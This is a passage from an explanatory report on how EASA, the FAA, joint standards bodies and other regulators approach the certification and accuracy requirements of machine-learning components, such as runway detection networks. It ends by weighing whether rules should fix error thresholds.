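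That list also includes Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper, published on 3 June 2026. EASA (2026) announced that it adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with no person present. Comments were due by 12 August, and in September the agency still called the issue "proposed". The runway network, a Level 1 system trained on labelled images, was already within the scope of Issue 02. According to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, EASA's examples of possible uses include detecting runway incursions from aircraft and detecting foreign objects on runways.

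### The American route

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started from individual applications instead of a general framework. An applicant with an unusual design can agree with the FAA on how to show that it meets the existing rules, and an issue paper records the agreement. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, used this process for a neural network. (Cofer works for Collins, and his two co-authors work for helicopter makers.)

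The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot and replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because it could do little harm. It is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The company submitted test results and a description of the network, its operational design domain, its training data and its training process. The FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how this kind of evidence can satisfy the requirements. The network still had to meet all the usual requirements for level D.

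The case shows that a neural network can fit into the existing process, but it was probably far easier than the runway network would be. Collins already had an algorithm that computes the recommended altitude. If the algorithm's answers count as right, a tester can generate as many labelled test cases as computing time allows, so 4,603 tests are easy to produce. For a runway camera, a person has to establish what was on the runway. The cruise-level network also takes a limited set of flight data as input, whereas a camera can record things nobody anticipated.

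The FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model, for which it expects applicants to define requirements and supply evidence:

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the development data |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside its operational design domain and outside it |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error when the model is in use |
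| Level of confidence | A quantitative statistical assessment of how good the calculated output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes slightly |
| Data completeness | Whether the development data cover the valid range of inputs |

Several of these words have other meanings elsewhere. For a detector, precision is the share of alarms that are real, and sensitivity usually means the share of vehicles it finds. "Level of confidence" is the most troublesome, because it could mean the score a model gives a single answer or the statistical confidence of a bound on the error rate. A vendor could report 99% for either, so the applicant and the FAA need to agree on the meaning before testing starts.

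The list does not specify how low the expected error must be. As in Europe, the limit depends on what the function does and what happens when it fails.

### A shared standard, and the first approvals

Aircraft makers sell worldwide and would like to show compliance only once. For ordinary software they can, because the European and American authorities accept the same standard. EUROCAE and SAE, the European and American bodies that publish many aviation standards, set up a joint group to work towards a common standard for machine learning. The group published EUROCAE's *ER-022* (2021), an analysis of why the existing standards cannot be reliably used for AI. It has since been drafting a development standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

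Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the standard's first release covers only levels C and D, because the group could not agree on guidance for A and B. The release was due in mid-2026, and it is unclear whether it has come out. EASA worried mainly that the standard would arrive too late for the agency's own rules. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and includes too little on evaluating the finished one.

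A certification authority needs both records of the development process and an evaluation of the finished network. Good process records make careless mistakes less likely, but two teams can follow the same process and produce networks with very different miss rates in the rain. The evaluation also depends on the process, because its result is invalid if the developers trained the network on the test images.

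It is also unclear how many approvals have followed. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be systems that warn pilots of a runway overrun, followed by systems that detect other aircraft. EASA has studied uncertainty estimates for aircraft detection. *CoDANN II*, its joint report with Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, has a section on estimating and validating uncertainty. But there seems to be no public record of an aviation authority certifying a learned component that reports its own uncertainty. The approved issue paper for Collins records an agreed way to show compliance and does not certify a product.

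### Other fields

The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many fields. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 13 requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any known circumstances that may affect it. The provider chooses the metrics. Neither article requires the system to report a confidence for each answer. In aviation, these requirements take effect through the aviation rules, so EASA is writing its own rules for AI.

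The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will apply later than planned. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed changes to the AI Act and the EU's basic aviation regulation. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the adopted version postpones the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply harmonised standards, which would give providers a recognised way to comply. The standards were originally due in 2025, but the bodies were still drafting them when the Commission proposed the delay.

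For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) describes how to derive safety requirements for AI components and argue that they are met. It discusses properties such as robustness and generalisation but lets the developer set the limits for them. DIN SPEC 92005 (2024), from the German standards institute, is about uncertainty quantification in machine learning. It helps developers select, document and check a method but sets no threshold for a good enough estimate.

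The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and breaking down the results by relevant patient groups. Such guidance is not binding, and acceptable performance depends on the device and its intended use.

| Text | Does it name a metric? | Does it set a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
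| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Kinds of metric, with some formulas as examples | No, the applicant proposes one |
| The FAA's six characteristics | Kinds of metric | No, the applicant defines requirements |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 15 | Accuracy in general, the provider chooses the metric | No, only an "appropriate" level |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Properties and possible measures | No |
| DIN SPEC 92005 | Possible measures of uncertainty | No |
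| FDA draft guidance | Common performance measures | No general one |

### Should the rules fix thresholds?

An authority could avoid many disputes by setting fixed limits in its rules, such as an ECE below 0.02 or a miss rate below one in 1,000. Applicants would know the requirements in advance, and every vendor would face the same test. Fixed limits would also stop a vendor from trying several metrics and reporting only the one with the best result, which is a real danger because the choice of calibration metric, proxy task or bound can reverse a comparison. Small authorities would benefit most, because they may not have a statistician who can challenge a vendor's proposal.

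The main difficulty is that the right limit depends on the rest of the system and how it is used. Pai's taxiing aircraft could tolerate a network that misses a sign in one image out of ten, because it has 12 chances to detect each sign and the pilots are also looking. That miss rate would be too high for a runway camera that a controller consults once before each landing. A single limit for "object detection in aviation" would be either stricter than the aircraft needs or too lax to make the runway camera safe.

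Vendors can also satisfy a fixed metric without making the system safer. Network A meets any limit on ECE, for example, while the far more useful network B might fail one. Rules also last longer than findings about networks. A rule based on the 2017 results that required vendors to lower their networks' confidence would have made the newer, underconfident networks worse.

Aviation authorities already base fixed thresholds on the harm a failure can do, which is sensible. The limits for minor and catastrophic failures apply to a function whatever technology performs it, and engineers can derive a limit for the network from them, as Pai did. EASA likewise asks that a system with a learned component carry no more risk than an equivalent traditional one.

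The rules could also usefully specify how a vendor measures error rates. An authority could require 99% statistical confidence for every claimed error rate, count ten images of the same parked tug as one test, and insist on separate results for missed vehicles and false alarms. It could also choose the test images itself, or have someone other than the vendor do so. These requirements do not depend on the type of network, so they should not go out of date quickly. The vendor could still argue for a lenient limit because controllers look out of the window, but it would have to measure how often they do by the same rules.
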